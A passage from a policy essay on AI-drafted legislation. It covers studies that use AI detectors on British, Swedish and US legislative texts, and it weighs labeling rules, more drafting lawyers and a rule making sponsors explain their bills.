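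The researchers then applied it to recent documents, first as whole texts and then paragraph by paragraph, ignoring paragraphs with uncertain results. The documents from 2021 and early 2022 predate ChatGPT, so anything flagged in them is presumably a false alarm.

| Documents | Period | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK written statements | 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% |
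| UK written statements | January–April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | 2021–22 session | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions | 2025–26 session, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The Swedish result is stronger. At the average rate for the period studied, 6.5% is roughly 175 motions a session, and the share rose every year. In Britain, the share of whole texts flagged was still only 0.23% in 2025. The 2026 figure covers four months and probably amounts to about half a dozen statements, so the rise in flagged paragraphs is better evidence for Britain. The detector may miss heavily edited text or text from other models. It may also flag writing by people who have picked up a chatbot's style, an error that would not show up in documents from 2021.

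None of these documents is a statute. Ministers use written statements to tell Parliament about policy, and a Swedish motion is a member's proposal, usually asking the government to do something. The study shows that parliamentarians or their staff use AI without saying so, but it doesn't show that anyone voted on a law they didn't understand.

For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran US bills and the Congressional Record through a commercial AI detector. It flagged about 26% of "extensions of remarks," the often ceremonial texts that members insert into the Record, as largely AI-written, but only 3% of floor speeches. Decker found no sign that AI had changed the policy content of bills. The work is a blogger's preliminary analysis, and after discovering an error, Decker withdrew a finding about staff who change offices.

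A legislature that used a detector to enforce labels could wrongly flag bills written by people. The House drafting office prepared 30,494 bills in one recent Congress. Even if people had written all of them, a detector with the British false-alarm rate for whole texts would flag about 40, and at the paragraph rate it would flag more than 700. The real figure could be much higher, because statutory language is so uniform and this detector wasn't trained on it.

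The easiest way to comply with a labeling rule is to label everything. If every bill carries a note saying that AI may have assisted, readers can't use the note to decide which bill to check. A more useful label would identify the clauses a model drafted and the person who checked them. Defenders of labels could fairly reply that fellow legislators have little else to go on, since Suvanto and colleagues cite studies in which people recognized AI text at close to chance. The Porto Alegre councilman hid ChatGPT's role to get his proposal to a vote, which supports labeling but also shows why people leave labels off.

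### More lawyers and better tools

None of these rules adds people who can read a bill. A legislature could add such readers by hiring more drafting lawyers and giving them tools at least as good as those their clients use. The POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* quotes House rules that call for AI tools to help draft and compare texts more efficiently, but the drafting office has had little money to try such tools.

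In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson asked House appropriators for $1 million to set up a nonpartisan AI support office, starting with six staff. It would train members' offices and committees and hold office hours. Wilson also proposed a $650,000 fund with which eight support agencies could each compare at least two AI products. The people who do the substantive work would lead the comparisons. The Congressional Budget Office would get $250,000 and the House drafting office $50,000, or about $640 for each of its lawyers. A further $500,000 would speed up security reviews of new software, which can take more than a year.

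These are small sums, and the fund would let the lawyers find out what helps before the House made a large purchase. But a support office would mostly teach people to use AI, and aides who draft faster may give the lawyers more to fix. The training would protect members better if it also covered how to question a draft and when to send it to counsel.

Appropriators decide whether any of this happens, and reform has been slow. Roll Call's *‘A forever project’* (2026) reports that a House panel on modernization has closed 152 of the more than 200 recommendations it inherited, with 71 fully carried out. The panel asked for new ideas in August 2026. Norma Torres, its senior Democrat, said everyone in government was "sort of scrambling" to keep up. Some reformers worry that hard questions such as staffing levels will be neglected.

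Staff capacity is harder to fake than a label, because anyone can count the lawyers. But a legislature could hire lawyers and still let leaders rewrite a bill after the lawyers had finished. New drafters also take about seven years to train, so the benefit would come slowly.

### Making sponsors explain their bills

The most direct way to find out whether anyone understands a clause is to ask, and some legislatures already do. In the British House of Commons, a committee normally goes through a government bill clause by clause, and a minister answers members' questions with officials nearby to help. When Congress's tax committees mark up a bill, staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation usually walk members through it and take questions. In both cases the person answering can rely on a team. A known weakness of the British practice is that the government can limit the committee's time, and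 clauses the committee doesn't reach pass without debate.

Some American proposals aim to make legislators read bills. The Read the Bills Act, which Senator Rand Paul has introduced, would require members voting for a bill to swear that they had read it or heard it read in full. A member could truthfully swear this without understanding the bill, for example after listening to 1,000 pages of amendments to statutes they had never seen.

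House rules also show how a required explanation can become a formality. Since 2011 every member introducing a bill has had to state which constitutional power allows Congress to pass it. The House checks only that there is a statement, so sponsors can comply by citing the section of the Constitution that lists most of Congress's powers. The rules on earmarks, which direct money to particular recipients, are more useful. A member who requests one must do so in writing under their own name, state its purpose and certify that they have no financial interest in it. Under a similar rule for other provisions, Senator Specter would have learned who wanted the US attorneys clause before he voted on it.

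No legislature appears to have adopted a rule that requires sponsors to answer questions about any provision, including how it got into the bill. The questions could cover a random sample of clauses. If 10% of a bill's clauses were ones nobody could explain, asking about 20 clauses chosen at random would expose at least one of them 88% of the time. The sponsor could bring staff to help answer. Someone other than the sponsor would have to choose the clauses, and there would have to be time to fix or remove any that nobody could explain.

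There are good objections. The minority party could use the questioning to delay bills it opposed. A senator who had agreed to leave a phrase vague might not want to say so in public. The House majority could also waive the rule, as it can already waive the requirement that members have 72 hours to look at a bill before voting. Leaders would be most tempted to do so for the rushed bills that most needed questioning.

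A sponsor could also read out answers that a chatbot had written. Follow-up questions would make this harder to hide, especially questions about who had asked for the clause and what alternatives they had rejected. Preparing with a chatbot would be fine as long as the sponsor could then answer without its help.
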